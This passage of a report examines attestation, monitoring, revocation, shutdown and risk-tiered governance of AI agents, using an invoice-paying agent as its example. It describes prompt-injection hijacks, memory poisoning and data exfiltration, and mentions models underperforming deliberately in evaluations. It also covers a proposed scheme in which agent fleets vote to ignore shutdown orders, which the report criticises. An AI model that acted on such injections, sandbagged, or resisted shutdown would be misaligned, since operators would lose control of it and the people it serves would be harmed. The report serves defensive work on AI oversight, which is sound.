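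In the normal phases, the gateways denied every call. In the fault phases, the second receiver acknowledged and stored every revocation, but its gateways let through 112 of the 225 calls in every round, and all 112 took effect. Once the firewall rule was gone, the gateways again denied every call. The second set of servers gave identical numbers. The 49.78 per cent share reflects how many calls the design assigned to the cut-off gateways, so it isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail in practice.

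The sender could not have found the problem by being more careful. Liu and colleagues prove this by showing that a revocation that reaches every gateway and one that misses a gateway can leave identical records up to C3, so nobody who sees only those records can tell them apart. A second delivery route doesn't automatically help, because the sender regards an acknowledged message as delivered and no longer offers it.

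They therefore built a monitor that reports completion only when every listed gateway has sent a receipt, the observation period has ended and no forbidden call has succeeded. Only one of the eight test cases was a complete revocation. The rule "stored means complete" wrongly passed seven cases, the rule "all gateways have confirmed" wrongly passed five, and the monitor wrongly passed none. The team designed these cases to test the monitor, so the results illustrate the differences more than they measure accuracy. The monitor also can't confirm revocation at a gateway that nobody listed.

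The last experiment used a live AI agent, which chose its next step after each reply. Liu and colleagues revoked its authority after its first tool call, in 20 runs with full delivery and 20 with one path blocked. With full delivery, the gateways denied all 31 calls the agent made after that. With one path blocked, all 344 later calls went through, and 145 changes to files and databases followed. The experiment covered only one model and ten tasks, few of which the agent completed correctly.

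The bank should ask for gateway receipts and have the gateways' cached permissions expire within minutes, in case a gateway is cut off.

### Withdrawing access is not stopping the agent

The agent that made those 31 denied calls was still running. Revocation had blocked its access to tools, but the program kept reading replies, querying its model and trying again. A revoked agent that is still running keeps the data and keys in its memory, and it can still use any service that doesn't check for revocation.

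Halting the computation is a separate step that a different party must take. The bank can withdraw payment authority on its own, but it can't switch off a machine in someone else's data centre. The wholesaler can shut down its virtual machine, and the cloud provider can stop it from outside through the hypervisor. Stopping the machine doesn't withdraw access, though. An access token that the agent passed to another agent remains valid, payments already in the bank's queue go ahead, and the wholesaler can restart the same image. After a suspicious payment, the bank should first cut off access, which it can do fastest, and then have the wholesaler or cloud provider stop the machine.

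Attestation is of little use in confirming that the machine has stopped, because a machine that is switched off can't sign a statement saying so. When the machine stops responding, the bank can't tell whether it was switched off, the network failed, or somebody disconnected it and left it running. The bank can confirm that nobody has renewed the agent's credentials and that the gateways are refusing its calls, but it has to rely on the cloud provider or the wholesaler to confirm the shutdown itself.

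To resume work, the agent should start from an approved image and go through attestation as it did at launch. If a malicious invoice caused the unusual payment, the invoice's text may still be in the agent's saved memory. No reference value covers that memory, so somebody has to inspect or discard it.

### Retirement and the destruction of sealed keys

Agents can outlast their purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that when an agent is still running after the user session that authorised it ends, the organisation needs a rule on whether its credentials expire, transfer or require a new authorisation. If the clerk who set up the invoice agent leaves the company, someone should take over responsibility for the agent or retire it.

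To retire the agent, the wholesaler revokes its certificates, the verifier deletes its reference values, and the register lists it as retired. The agent's data remains on encrypted disks, in backups and perhaps in forgotten copies. Finding and erasing every copy may be impossible, but destroying the key makes them all unreadable at once.

An agent seals its data by encrypting it so that only the approved program in a TEE can recover it. If a key broker holds the sealing key, the broker can destroy it. But some TEEs, including Intel SGX, can instead compute the key from the program's identity and a secret built into the chip. Nobody can destroy that key, because the same program on the same chip can compute it again at any time. An agent that its owner may want to retire permanently should therefore encrypt its records with a key from the broker.

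The wholesaler has to stop every copy of the agent before the broker deletes anything, because a running copy has the key in memory and could save the data again under another key. The broker must also delete its own backups of the key. The records of what the agent paid, and on whose authority, need a separate key that is not deleted, since an auditor may ask for them years after the agent is gone.

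## Can attestation show that an agent behaves well?

Before each payment, the bank can demand proof that the wholesaler is running the approved invoice agent, but the approved agent can still make a bad payment. It might mistake a credit note for an invoice and pay a supplier that owes the wholesaler money. It might follow an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in a delivery note. Or training might have given its model a bad goal, such as clearing as many invoices as possible, which leads it to approve doubtful ones. In all three cases, the measurements match their reference values before, during and after the payment.

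Otsuka and colleagues call it a category error to assume that "cryptographic correctness implies semantic correctness". In their example, a malicious prompt takes control of an agent, which then copies sensitive records out of a database. The TEE correctly confirms that the loaded code is approved. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, correctly confirms that the agent had permission to read the database. Both checks pass because neither examines why the agent acted.

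Such takeovers happen often. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One target was Claude for Chrome, which operates a web browser, and one method was to poison an agent's memory. Unwanted instructions can also come from an established company. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and operating instructions as part of its measures against abuse, and that the company has said it will stop. An agent's hash would not have changed if it had complied.

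Designers have therefore tried attesting more than the agent's code, including test scores, safety filters, the facts behind an action and records of what the agent did.

### Attesting properties instead of binaries

The problem predates AI agents. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) objected that ordinary attestation "says nothing about program behavior". A relying party wants to know whether a program obeys a security policy, but attestation only identifies the program, so the relying party has to trust the vendor about how it behaves. The paper also points out that users install patches in different combinations. Ten optional patches allow 1,024 versions of a program, each with its own hash that someone has to approve.

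Haldar and colleagues instead use a language runtime, the software that executes programs written in a language such as Java. They call it a virtual machine, but it differs from the kind that cloud providers rent out. The runtime controls every step of the program, so it can check the program's behaviour for a remote party and sign the result. They tried this on a simplified version of Gnutella, a file-sharing network whose members accepted one another's messages unchecked, so an attacker could overload a victim's computer by falsely announcing that it held a popular file.

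In the prototype, a server sent a small checking program to each member's runtime, and the runtime passed every outgoing message to that program. The program confirmed that the member announced only its own network address and offered only files that existed on its disk. Exchanging 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds, with or without the checks. The team had no trusted hardware, so its chain of signatures started at the operating system.

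This approach still depends on a hash, because the remote party must know that the runtime and its libraries are genuine. Someone also has to write the desired behaviour as a test. A few lines of code can compare two network addresses, but no one can write a similar test for "pays only what the wholesaler really owes", since that depends on orders, deliveries and sometimes a dispute with the supplier.

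Property-based attestation, a related idea from the same period, leaves the judgement to an outside authority. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a scheme in which the authority supplies the reference values of all configurations that have a certain property, and the verifier accepts any of them. An auditor could certify twenty versions of the invoice agent as enforcing the payment ceiling, and the bank could accept whichever one was running. Imamura points out that somebody must still inspect each configuration, which is a problem when the code is secret, and that the authority's signature doesn't prove that anyone inspected anything.

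### Attested test scores

A TEE can run the inspection itself and sign the result. Chantasantitam and colleagues define a model property as a relationship between an operation, its inputs and its outputs. Examples are "this model came from fine-tuning that model on this dataset" and "this model got this score on this benchmark". Their system performs the operation inside a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the hashes together.

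Training data is often too large for protected memory, and training programs read it from disk in random order. The system therefore hashes each record as the program reads it, using a type of hash that gives the same total in any order. On Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100, common operations took less than 11 per cent longer than in the same confidential environment without these measurements.

*Attestable Audits* extends the chain to the model's users. One TEE runs a safety benchmark and publishes the signed score. A second TEE later serves the model and checks that the model's hash matches the one in the published result. With each reply, it signs a statement that links the model, the score, the prompt and the reply, so a user can confirm that the reply came from the tested model. Imamura suggests a similar audit of a proprietary model's resistance to malicious prompts, which would be useful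 to the bank.

A score, however, describes how a model did on a set of test cases, while a user wants to know about one reply. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 produced toxic text in 2.4 per cent of the cases in one benchmark. The signed statement would link this score to every later reply, but wouldn't show which replies were toxic. The paper also cites research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and a TEE would sign their misleading scores too.

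Allen and colleagues describe another kind of audit, for code that must stay secret. A language model in a TEE reads an agent's proprietary code, checks it for back doors, unsafe dependencies and known weaknesses, and issues a reputation score tied to the code's hash. The strength of this evidence depends on the method used. Imamura notes that a proof checker can establish a theorem under stated assumptions, whereas fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs) shows only that no failure occurred during that round of testing. A language model's opinion is closer to the fuzzing result.

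### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, replies or tool calls, using fixed rules or a model trained to recognise unsafe content. Developers can advertise a guardrail but leave it switched off. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to detect this.

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a public wrapper program, through which all the agent's inputs and outputs have to pass. The TEE measures the wrapper when it loads.
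2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent, which the TEE doesn't measure.
3. A user sends a message. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail and produces a reply.
4. The TEE signs a document containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the message and reply.
5. The user computes the expected measurement from the public source code and compares both values.

This reverses the usual arrangement by measuring everything except the agent. The developer can keep the prompt secret and change it daily without new reference values.

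Jin and colleagues tested the scheme with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages on platforms such as Telegram. It ran in Nitro Enclaves, isolated environments that rely on Amazon's hypervisor, so users have to trust Amazon. The researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the agent's reply in another 100. The user's check detected every change.

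The enclave made each step 25 to 38 per cent slower:

| Step | In the enclave | Outside it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
| Reply to a message from the safety dataset | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki, which searches the web | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 27.8% |
| Reply to a message from the factual dataset | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |

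Jin and colleagues report an average increase of 34 per cent, which matches the mean of the two safety rows; the mean of all four rows is 30 per cent. Signing added a tenth of a second, and a user could check the signature in five milliseconds. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent, 18.5 times as much, because the enclave needs a larger machine to hold the whole guardrail environment in memory. This raises the monthly cost from roughly 8 to 140 dollars, which would matter little to a bank but might matter to a hobbyist.

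The guardrails performed much worse than the cryptography. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe messages, and 41 per cent of the messages it flagged were safe. Loki missed 19 per cent of the false claims. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise their scheme as proof of safety.

The guardrail has to be public so that users can compute its measurement, but this also lets a dishonest developer test wordings on a private copy until a harmful one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof alongside misleading advice. The unmeasured agent could also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer supply only prompts, not executable code.

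In the experiments, the enclave called outside services for every model, including Llama Guard. The measurement therefore covered the program that requested a safety verdict, but not the model that produced it. Jin and colleagues leave each user to decide whether to trust those services.

For the invoice agent, proof that the guardrail ran is more useful when the guardrail applies a fixed rule than when it has to make a judgement. Omega's policy engine could enforce a rule that compares an amount with 10,000 euros, and proof that this check ran is strong evidence that the rule was followed. Deciding whether an invoice is genuine requires judgement, and a classifier can get it wrong, so proof that the classifier ran is only as useful as the classifier is accurate.

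### Independent evidence for each action

A pharmacist can supply a controlled drug without knowing how the doctor reached the diagnosis, but the rules require a verified patient record, a check for dangerous drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate source. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) applies this institutional model to AI. The agent can plan freely but has no authority to carry out high-risk actions. A separate program, the hub, holds that authority and requires evidence before using it.

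The invoice agent could pay a supplier as follows.

1. The agent tells the hub which payment it wants to make. The hub replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the facts it needs confirmed.
2. The agent asks independent sources, which Salfeld-Nebgen calls oracles, to confirm these facts. The warehouse confirms that the goods arrived, and the supplier's bank confirms who owns the account. Each source signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
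3. The agent takes the answers to the hub. The hub checks every signature, identifier and expiry time, and makes sure that no answer is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule to the confirmed facts and refuses unless the rule permits the payment. It then either pays or gives the agent a token for this payment alone, and records the decision in a log that reveals tampering.

Salfeld-Nebgen compares the agent to a courier, because it carries the evidence but can't forge it without the sources' keys. In this model, an "attestation" is a signed statement about a fact in the world, whereas remote attestation concerns a machine's software. Both apply when a condition requires a calculation, such as a drug dose, because the agent can run approved code in a TEE and submit the result with hardware evidence.

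This model can stop an attack that nobody has noticed. If a hidden instruction causes the agent to try to pay a fraudster's account, the supplier's bank won't confirm that the account belongs to the supplier, so the hub refuses the payment.

The same work describes a rule that lets an agent release new software only if it has passed tests covering at least 80 per cent of its code. The software also needs two approvals from reviewers, no unresolved comments and no serious known vulnerabilities. The sample message from the testing service contains the test result and the request's identifier, but not the version tested. The hub and the testing service would therefore have to agree on which version the identifier refers to. Otherwise, an agent could have one version tested and release another.

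Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept but reports no measurements or attack tests, so the case for the model rests on argument and on its long use in human institutions. Several weaknesses are clear from the design:

- **A source can sign something false.** The hub knows who signed an answer but can't tell whether it is true. If the warehouse belongs to the wholesaler, its signature also gives the bank little protection against a dishonest wholesaler. The supplier's bank is a better witness.
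- **Facts can change.** A licence may lapse between the check and the action, so these answers have the same gap as short-lived attestation results.
- **Legitimate steps can add up to harm.** A corrupt supplier could split a fraudulent bill for 29,700 euros into three invoices of 9,900, each with an order and a delivery to match. Every payment would satisfy the rule.
- **The rule covers only the actions somebody lists.** An organisation first has to decide which actions are risky enough to need it, and collecting several signatures is too slow for routine ones.

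Salfeld-Nebgen also concedes that the hub can't verify whether the agent's request reflects what its owner wanted. Fresh hardware evidence before a payment wouldn't show this either.

### Monitoring an agent's behaviour

An organisation can also monitor what an agent does and compare it with the agent's assigned job. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) built AEGIS, which does this on scientific computing clusters, where many research groups share machines and storage. They were mainly concerned with authorised agents that an attacker has hijacked. Such an agent has its user's valid credentials and permissions, so access controls don't block it, and it can smuggle out data through its ordinary encrypted connection to a language model.

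AEGIS gives each agent a profile of permitted behaviour and ties it to the agent's job number in Slurm, the software that schedules work on the cluster. The profile limits which files the agent may read, which addresses it may contact, how much data it may send, which tools it may run and which other agents it may share data with. A user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model derive one from the task description.

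On each machine, a small monitoring program in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens files, transfers data, connects to other computers or starts programs. Every second it sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares the summary with the profile. Depending on the violation, AEGIS can slow the job down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials. The verifier also compares agents with one another, and AEGIS raises an alert if one writes to a file and another reads it shortly afterwards without permission to share data.

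#### Four attacks and 42 harmless actions

Li, Niu and colleagues ran four types of attack on a real machine, three times each. AEGIS detected all twelve attacks, with a median delay of about half a second for each type. The delay arose because the researchers launched each attack halfway through a one-second interval. The hijacked agents sent some data before AEGIS detected the attacks.

| How the attacker reached the agent | What AEGIS detected | Median data sent before detection |
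|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a shared data file | A forbidden file and a forbidden address | 68 bytes |
| Text left in a temporary folder that several users share | A forbidden network connection | 50 bytes |
| A compromised tool | Access to a sensitive file, then an attempt to send out data | 519 bytes |
| Two agents working together | A forbidden file and unauthorised sharing | 503 bytes |

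Fifty bytes is very little for a research dataset, but it is enough to hold a 32-byte encryption key. Half a second would also be too late for the bank, since a single message can send a payment.

In a second set of tests on recorded attacks, AEGIS again detected all four. Three conventional defences (network leak prevention, file auditing and a strict sandbox) each detected two, and a tool that analysed each agent separately detected none. AEGIS detected all four only with an optional component, off by default, that looks for known malicious phrases. Without it, AEGIS missed one attack, the compromised tool. Switching off any one of three other mechanisms also made AEGIS miss one attack.

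To measure false alarms, the team ran six ordinary workflows with 42 actions in total, some deliberately close to the permitted limits. AEGIS raised no alerts. That is encouraging, but with only 42 actions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence, assuming the actions were independent). An agent that performs thousands of actions a day would be unusable at that rate.

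Monitoring slowed file reading by 28 per cent in a stress test that only read files. Li, Niu and colleagues consider this a pessimistic upper bound. The overhead was 4 per cent in a simulated cluster with 500 agents. Verification took less than 0.06 per cent of the processor's time.

#### Harm within the permitted limits

A profile can't prevent harm done through actions it permits. If it lets an agent read a file and send a certain volume of data to an address, the agent can leak the file there in small amounts without breaking a rule. A hijacked agent could also falsify a simulation's results while reading only permitted files. Otsuka and colleagues raise the same objection to agent behavioural contracts, which list what an agent must and must not do and can shut it down after a violation. An agent with a bad goal passes every check as long as it obeys the contract. Li, Niu and colleagues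 accept that their guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and want people to review profiles wherever the stakes are high.

AEGIS also assumes that the kernel, the monitoring program and the scheduler are trustworthy. This is reasonable on a research cluster, because the organisation that runs the monitor also wants to protect the data. In the invoice case, the wholesaler controls the kernel, so a signed summary would be another self-report. The bank would want the monitor inside the confidential virtual machine, where hardware could measure it along with the kernel. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists hardware-backed attestation of an agent's actions as an open gap. It predicts that TEEs will be hard to adapt to language models, because the models need a lot of memory and give variable outputs.

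### Signed records of actions

If nobody stops a bad action, an investigator will want a reliable record of it. Sokolov uses the term "action evidence package" for the signed entry that an agent's runtime writes for each action, and proposes tying each package to evidence about the platform that produced it.

The combined evidence supports two separate verdicts. One concerns permission, and is Authorised, Unauthorised or Indeterminate. The other concerns the platform:

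- **Attested** means that the measurements match their reference values.
- **Contested** means that the evidence is authentic but the measurements don't match.
- **Expired** means that the evidence, or something needed to check it, is out of date.

The four cases in Sokolov's workstation experiment with an emulated TPM received these verdicts:

| Case | What Sokolov changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
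| A | Nothing | Attested |
| B | The placeholder for the model's measurement | Contested |
| C | The nonce, while reusing the quote from case A | Expired |
| Binding test | The outcome, while keeping the quote from case A | Rejected, with no platform verdict |

Case B is the most useful to an investigator because the record looks correct on its own. The binding test shows that an operator can't keep a valid quote and later attach a more favorable outcome to it.

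The experiment covered three of the nine possible combinations of the two verdicts, because the test record was authorised by design. It also covered only one way for evidence to expire. The sample outcome was fixed, whereas a language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so an investigator who reran the right model on the same invoice might get a different answer. To reproduce the original answer, the record would also have to include the model's sampling settings and the state of its random-number generator, and the calculations would have to run in exactly the same way.

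None of this proves that the reported outcome occurred. Suppose the invoice agent's runtime records "4,200 euros paid" when the bank refused the payment. The TPM receives a hash of that record and signs it. Nobody can alter the record afterwards without detection, but it was false from the start. In the later draft on action evidence, Sokolov states that tying a record to the platform doesn't turn a self-reported outcome into an independently observed one. Even a hardware TPM would prove only that the hash it received contributed to the signed state. The experiment also didn't tie the runtime's own signing key to the platform's measurements.

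Altering an old record in a chain breaks the links that follow it, but an operator can still remove the most recent records or show different chains to different auditors without breaking any links. Hashing also gives only limited privacy, because someone who can guess the supplier and the amount can hash the guess and see whether it matches.

An agent's record of a payment is fairly simple to check. The bank knows whether it moved the money, so it can compare the agent's record with its own, or sign a receipt as *Notarized Agents* proposes. But if the agent records that it compared an invoice with the delivery note before paying, that comparison happened inside its own runtime, where no outside party could observe it. The bank then has to rely on its review of the code that makes the comparison and writes the record.

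## How do tiered schemes match controls to risk?

The bank has good reason to check the invoice agent every few minutes. Few operators would pay for the same checks on a chatbot that tells customers when a shop is open. A rough bound on the loss during an exposure window shows how far apart the two agents are:

greatest loss ≤ largest payment × payments per second × exposure window

An altered invoice agent that sends one payment of 10,000 euros a second could take 3.75 million euros in a 375-second window. The chatbot can't make payments, so the loss from payments would be zero however long the window lasts.

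A uniform rule sets the same window for the payment agent and the chatbot. If every agent needs a new attestation result once a day, an altered payment agent has more than 24 hours to empty the account. If every agent needs one every five minutes, the chatbot must attest 288 times a day, and it may also need a far more expensive machine, as the guardrail did in the experiment by Jin and colleagues. Operators of harmless agents would then have a reason to avoid the scheme.

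### The five tiers of AIGA

*AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, an internet draft by Aylward (2026), ties attestation to risk tiers. It grades agents by six criteria: potential for harm, financial impact, data sensitivity, autonomy, ability to modify themselves, and whether their actions can be undone.

| Tier | Examples | Required protection | Approval | Check-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
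| T0, minimal | Chatbots, filters | Software attestation | Audit only | Every 24 hours |
| T1, low | Coding assistants, content creators | Software attestation and an audit | Asynchronous, 5 seconds | Every hour |
| T2, medium | Trading bots, vehicles | Certified hardware or a TEE | Asynchronous, 1 second | Every 5 minutes |
| T3, high | Critical infrastructure, artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Several TEEs and a hardware security module, a device that guards keys | Synchronous, 100 milliseconds | Continuous |
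| T4, restricted | Weaponised systems, export-controlled AGI | An air gap (no outside network connection) and control by several parties | A person in the loop | Real time |

Aylward calls the table illustrative and adjustable. The draft gives no thresholds or weights for the six criteria, so two authorities could put the same agent in different tiers. Some entries also conflict. For example, a T4 agent is air-gapped, yet it must check in constantly and may never work offline. Meeting these requirements would require a private link, which the draft doesn't describe.

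In the two lowest tiers, "software attestation" means that a program computes a keyed hash over its own code and a nonce, without hardware backing. At T2, a trusted execution environment (TEE) signs a report that contains the program's hash. At T3 and T4, the program and the model must run under at least two TEEs of different design, and the verifier must check a report from each, so an attacker would need working exploits against all of them at the same time.

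At each check-in, the agent sends evidence to an authority, which acts as the verifier and returns a "liveness token". This is a short-lived attestation result that identifies the agent's key and the particular installation, and states when it expires. Two details of the design could weaken it:

- **The check-in interval isn't the token's lifetime.** The authority sets the two separately. It could demand a check-in every five minutes and still issue tokens that last an hour, and the token's lifetime is what counts towards the exposure window.
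- **The check-in message has no field for a hardware report.** It carries an "integrity status" and an audit summary, while the draft lists the attestation itself only in the opening handshake. Unless implementers add a new report to each check-in, the token rests on the program's own statement about its condition.

### The immutable kernel

AIGA's "kernel" is a small trusted program that sits between the agent and the outside world, not the operating system's kernel. It enforces policy, keeps the log, communicates with the authority and contains the kill switch. It must intercept code execution, network connections, file changes, new processes, cryptographic operations and requests for computing resources.

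1. The agent attempts the operation, and the kernel intercepts it.
2. The kernel looks in its local store of policies. If a valid one covers the operation, the kernel allows it.
3. Otherwise, the kernel asks the authority. At T1 and T2 the request joins a queue and the agent receives the answer "pending". At T3 and T4 the operation blocks until the answer arrives.
4. The authority applies its policy and a risk score, then allows the operation, denies it or refers it to a person.
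5. The kernel carries out the decision and logs it.

Aylward's sample policy approves payments of up to 1,000 dollars automatically, sends larger ones to a finance review board and forbids all cryptocurrency transactions.

The kernel is immutable in the sense that the agent can't change its code, switch off its log or remove the kill switch. From T2 upwards, the agent also can't bypass approval. But every kernel eventually needs a security patch. The draft lists kernel updates as one kind of update but forbids modifying the kernel at every tier, so it's unclear how anyone would fix a flaw.

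Agents may propose changes to everything above the kernel. A council of five AI systems examines each proposal. If three of them consider it low-risk, the authority approves it automatically, but if any one considers it high-risk, a human board must decide. These rules conflict when, for example, three systems vote low-risk and two vote high-risk, and an implementer should then apply the stricter one. After approval, the change reaches the agents in stages, and the authority can order them to revert to an earlier version.

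### Authorities, identity and quarantine

A single worldwide authority would be an obvious target for hackers and governments. AIGA therefore has regional authorities, such as North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, under one offline root key. High-risk approvals and orders to shut down a whole fleet need the agreement of at least two regions. Every hour, the authorities publish a hash summarising their logs so that each can check the others.

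As a last defence against a corrupt authority, T3 and T4 agents can overrule it. If a fleet receives a correctly signed but suspicious order, such as one to shut down a hospital, the agents vote. When more than 75 per cent reject the order, the fleet ignores it, limits itself to operations already approved as safe, and alerts the human review board. This is risky because agents in a fleet often run the same model, so a fault or hidden instruction that makes one of them dangerous may well affect them all. Dangerous agents would then be voting on whether to obey an order to stop. Hardware-protected keys can prove that the votes are genuine, but not that the agents casting them are trustworthy. Giving the decision to people in a second region would protect against a corrupt authority without this problem.

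The same majority helps replace identity keys, typically every 30 days. A T3 agent generates a new key inside its TEE, more than three quarters of its peers confirm its current identity and sign the new key, and the authority revokes the old one. A stolen key therefore works only until the next replacement. But an agent that works alone, like the wholesaler's, has no peers to confirm its identity or sign its new key.

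Agents that fail certification, break the rules repeatedly or run an altered kernel go on a quarantine list, which the authority publishes every 15 minutes. Cloud providers are supposed to refuse service to listed agents, and internet providers to block their traffic, partly through BGP, the protocol that directs traffic between networks. BGP works on blocks of addresses rather than individual programs, so blocking one agent in a shared data centre could also cut off other programs there. The scheme also needs the cooperation of companies that have no duty to take part. Aylward hopes to win over operators by offering certified agents easier market access, legal protection and cheaper insurance, and lets operators appeal against quarantine.

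### AIGA's standing and its predecessors

AIGA has no formal standing as a standard. The IETF's page for Aylward's draft, last updated in January 2026, lists it as an individual submission with no publication stream and no responsible area director (the IETF official who would steer it towards publication). The draft was due to expire on 30 July 2026, and Aylward doesn't appear to have renewed it.

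AIGA's one link to official work is the July 2026 version of Mihalcea's draft for the SEAT working group, which cites it as a use case. In that use case, a governance body checks the evidence to ensure that an agent does nothing unethical or harmful. Attestation can't ensure this, since an approved agent can still do harm. This is also the only use case in the draft without a stated requirement, so it doesn't commit the working group to any part of AIGA.

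Aylward's earlier proposal, *Distributed AI Accountability Protocol (DAAP) Version 2.0* (June 2025), used no fixed tiers. Low-risk agents checked in every 15 minutes, ordinary ones every 5 minutes, high-risk ones every minute, and all of them every 30 seconds or continuously in an emergency. The authority could shorten an agent's interval if its behaviour looked odd. Agents had to report a hash of their location, accurate to about 50 kilometres at low risk and 100 metres at high risk. They had to keep their keys in protected hardware only "when available". AIGA made protected hardware compulsory from T2, added approval for individual actions and regional authorities, and dropped the routine location reports. It also reduced check-ins for the least risky agents from 96 a day to one.

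The tiers first appeared in a now-expired November 2025 version of *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2025). In the January version, Aylward kept the table and added explanations of liveness tokens and of how the scheme fits the IETF's attestation vocabulary.

*Artificial Intelligence Governance Architecture (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026), a separate draft by the same author with the same abbreviation, was published 13 days before the protocol's second version. It sorts agents into risk classes from 0 to 5. Only classes 4 and 5 must run in a TEE, and they must send a hardware report every 60 seconds. These classes include agents that write code autonomously, whereas the protocol puts coding assistants at T1, with software attestation and an hourly check-in, so the boundary between software and hardware attestation is evidently not settled.

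### Ladders that grade other things

Several other proposals have numbered or named levels that look like risk tiers but measure something else. *Agent Authenticator*, by Ganesan (2026), grades how well a machine protects the agent's keys:

- **AL0:** the keys are in ordinary software.
- **AL1:** the keys are in the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only an identity issued by a cloud provider.
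- **AL2:** the keys are in dedicated secure hardware such as a TPM, but nothing isolates the agent's program from the host.
- **AL3:** the keys are in a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, and the hardware has measured the runtime.

The authenticator, a separate program that holds the agent's keys, converts the evidence from each maker's hardware into one of these "assurance levels". A verifier appraises the result, so a service doesn't have to understand every format. A developer's laptop typically reaches AL2, and a confidential virtual machine typically reaches AL3.

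*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lifecycle framework that sorts deployments into four tiers by the consequences of failure. "Critical" covers irreversible harm, as in healthcare or infrastructure, and "high" covers serious but recoverable harm, as in managing financial accounts. "Moderate" covers scheduling and research assistance, and "low" covers drafts that a person reviews. The tier determines how much testing and oversight a deployment needs at each of six stages, from specification to monitoring. The framework doesn't prescribe hardware, and Syed and colleagues say that nobody has validated it in practice.

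*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* grades the relationship between agents by the minimum governance that any two of them share. One organisation may own every agent, several organisations may share a framework, or there may be no central body. The invoice agent and the outside company's agent that checks bank details could belong to the second or third group, depending on whether their owners have agreed on rules.

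### Assurance and risk are separate axes

Suppose the wholesaler moves the invoice agent from a confidential virtual machine to an ordinary server with a TPM. Its assurance level falls from AL3 to AL2, but it can still spend as much money. If the bank instead raises the payment limit a hundredfold, the possible harm grows while the keys remain as well protected as before. The assurance level and the possible harm therefore can't be worked out from each other. An agent on poor hardware isn't necessarily low-risk, and moving it to better hardware is no reason to give it more authority.

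Somebody therefore has to write a policy that joins the two. Ganesan gives a short example: publishing a software package requires AL2 and human approval. The bank's policy for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Action | Risk | Minimum level | Evidence | Person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the account balance | Low | AL2 | A result less than 5 minutes old | No |
| Pay a known supplier up to 10,000 euros | Medium | AL3 | New evidence before the payment | No |
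| Pay a new supplier for the first time | High | AL3 | New evidence before the payment | Yes |
| Pay more than 10,000 euros | Above the agent's authority | None is enough | – | Refuse |

AIGA sets a fixed hardware requirement for each tier. This makes policies easier to write, but a bank, for example, can't require stronger hardware for one kind of payment without moving the whole agent to another tier. A policy could also use AR4SI's four grades of verdict as a further condition.

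Ganesan's design matches controls to risk through a mandate, a statement that a person signs with a passkey (a device-held key that replaces a password). The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the minimum assurance level, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. Ganesan hasn't yet built a full implementation, so there are no results on how well people write mandates.

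### Grading the agent or the action

An agent tier is easy to administer, because the authority can write it into a certificate that every service reads. But the invoice agent spends most of the morning reading documents and only seconds sending payments, so controls strict enough for the payments also slow down all the reading.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) assigns a risk tier to every tool in a registry of about 100 and hides each high-risk tool from the agent until the task record contains a particular fact. The funds-transfer tool appears only after another tool has established that the payment is confirmed, and the email-sending tool appears only after the recipient is confirmed. The protection depends on establishing these facts reliably. If a malicious invoice can cause a false confirmation, the transfer tool will still appear.

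Because risk depends on more than which tool an agent calls, Surapani and colleagues propose scoring each call before it happens. The score would reflect the type of action, the sensitivity of what it touches, whether untrusted text has influenced it, the chain of delegation behind it, and departures from the agent's usual behaviour. A payment just after the agent has read an unfamiliar email would score higher than the same payment under ordinary conditions. The score can determine whether a permitted action needs a person's approval or more logging, but they insist that a low score must never override a fixed prohibition.

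The bank needs to grade both agents and actions. Hardware has to be in place before the agent starts, so it makes sense to set it by agent tier, based on the most dangerous thing the agent can do. Approvals and fresh evidence can depend on the action. AIGA partly works this way. It denies T0 agents access to critical infrastructure, while T1 agents need asynchronous approval and T2 and T3 agents need synchronous approval.

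### Who assigns the tier, and when it changes

An operator saves money if its agent is assigned to a low tier, so it shouldn't make the final decision. In AIGA, the operator submits a description of the agent and a risk assessment. The regional authority then tests the agent's abilities, checks its kernel, attacks it in a sandbox and confirms the tier. A weakness remains in daily use because each request for approval includes the agent's own risk assessment. The authority should give this assessment little weight, since a hijacked agent would report a low risk.

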